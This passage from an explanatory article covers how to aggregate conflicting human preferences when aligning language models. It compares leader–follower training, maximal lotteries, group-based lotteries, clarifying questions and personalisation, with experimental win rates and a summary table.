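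Pásztor and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, another dataset of responses rated on several attributes. According to their preference model, the leader's responses beat Nash-MD-PG's 50.3% of the time. The follower's responses beat Nash-MD-PG's 59.4% of the time and the leader's 60.5% of the time. The follower has the advantage of a draft to improve, but a draft alone is not enough. When Nash-MD-PG revised its own responses, the new versions won only 49.3% of the time.

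In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.6%, compared with 35.0% for the leader. The follower did worse on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, with 61.9% accuracy compared with the leader's 71.7%. The untrained base model also did worse on IFEval in the follower's role, and Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may be a cause. Neither experiment isolates prompts with cyclic preferences, so both are better evidence for training models to revise their answers than for the leader–follower solution to a cycle.

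### Is a random answer acceptable to one user?

If a policy draws its answers from a balanced mixture, two people who ask the same medical question may get different advice, and so may one person who asks twice. The balance of the mixture is of little use to them. Pásztor and colleagues consider such randomness undesirable wherever consistency and reliability are critical.

A developer can remove part of the problem by drawing from the lottery once for each user and keeping the result. Each user then always gets the same answer, while answers across the population still follow the lottery. Similar users can still get different answers. A deterministic policy avoids this, but it gives the same people a low-ranked answer every time. If it always returns C, the annotator who ranks A ≻ B ≻ C always gets their last choice, whereas under the lottery this happens a fifth of the time.

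A more basic objection is that the lottery treats disagreement between people as uncertainty about one answer. If the five annotators want different things because they have different needs, the model should find out who is asking. Suppose it asks one question that separates the two people who rank B first from the other three. It can then give B to the first group and C to the second, where C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by two votes to one. This removes the cycle, and four of the five people get their favourite.

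Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method for choosing a lottery based on the groups a user belongs to. A user's settings or earlier conversations may reveal some of these groups. If the groups do not overlap, a developer can compute a separate maximal lottery for each. With K overlapping groups there can be up to 2^K combinations of memberships, and most would have too little data. Their algorithm instead keeps one lottery and one weight per group. Each user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups, and each new comparison updates all of those groups at once.

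With enough comparisons, no fixed mixture beats the resulting policy by much within any group, so the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues holds for each group separately. The bound approaches one, which means no loss, for groups whose members nearly agree on a favourite that the policy is allowed to return.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person in the training data. For each group, they divided the utility of the group's best fixed mixture by the utility the group received, then recorded the worst group's ratio. This worst-group ratio averaged 1.08 for their method, 1.28 for a single constrained maximal lottery and 1.12 for an untrained even split. The single lottery raised average utility across the population but left some groups worse off than they were under the even split.

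A second test used ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to six answers while playing sixteen personas. The figures were 1.07, 1.36 and 1.74. Both tests may overstate the method's benefit because the researchers deliberately included some groups whose preferences differed from the average, and the second test had no human raters. Still, they show that ignoring context can cause large losses even when a single lottery serves the average person well.

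Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. It also cannot settle issues that need one common answer, such as which requests a model should refuse for everybody. Some disagreement will remain however many questions are asked, because a group with the same needs can still have cyclic preferences. For such disagreements, Halpern and colleagues mention showing several responses side by side. A user who sees both B and C has an 80% chance of seeing their favourite.

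### The targets side by side

The next table applies each target to the five annotators. Average utility assumes a first choice is worth 1, a second 0.5 and a last 0. The lowest win rate is the worst result against any single fixed response. The Markov chain uses log-odds and a uniform reference policy.

| Target | Shares of A, B, C (%) | Users who get their favourite | Lowest win rate | Average utility |
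|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 20, 60, 20 | 36% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Borda winner | 0, 0, 100 | 40% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Proportional mixture | 20, 40, 40 | 36% | 48% | 0.52 |
| Markov chain | 25, 36, 39 | 35% | 46% | 0.51 |
| Leader's response | All B or all C | 40% | 40% | 0.50 or 0.60 |
| One clarifying question | 0, 40, 60 | 80% | 60% | 0.80 |
| Each user's own favourite | 20, 40, 40 | 100% | 80% | 1.00 |

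The proportional mixture and the fully personalised policy return each of the three responses at the same overall rate. The personalised policy satisfies all users because it matches responses to people, while the mixture satisfies 36%. The share of users satisfied varies much less among policies that treat everyone alike.

Some of the disagreement between these targets is about values. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so only a view about fairness can favour the first. Experiments also can't determine whether a 49% minority deserves 49% of the answers, or whether three people's mild preference should outweigh two people's strong one.

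Other disagreements depend on facts that a developer could measure. Borda's advantage in the table depends on how much people value their second choices, which ratings or repeated comparisons would reveal. Collecting both ratings and comparisons for the same responses would show whether the maximal lottery loses much average utility in practice or only in the worst case. Adding paraphrases to real candidate lists and recomputing the lottery would show how often near-duplicates change it. For cycles, the most useful test is to ask annotators the reasons for their choices, group them by those reasons and check whether the cycle persists within each group.
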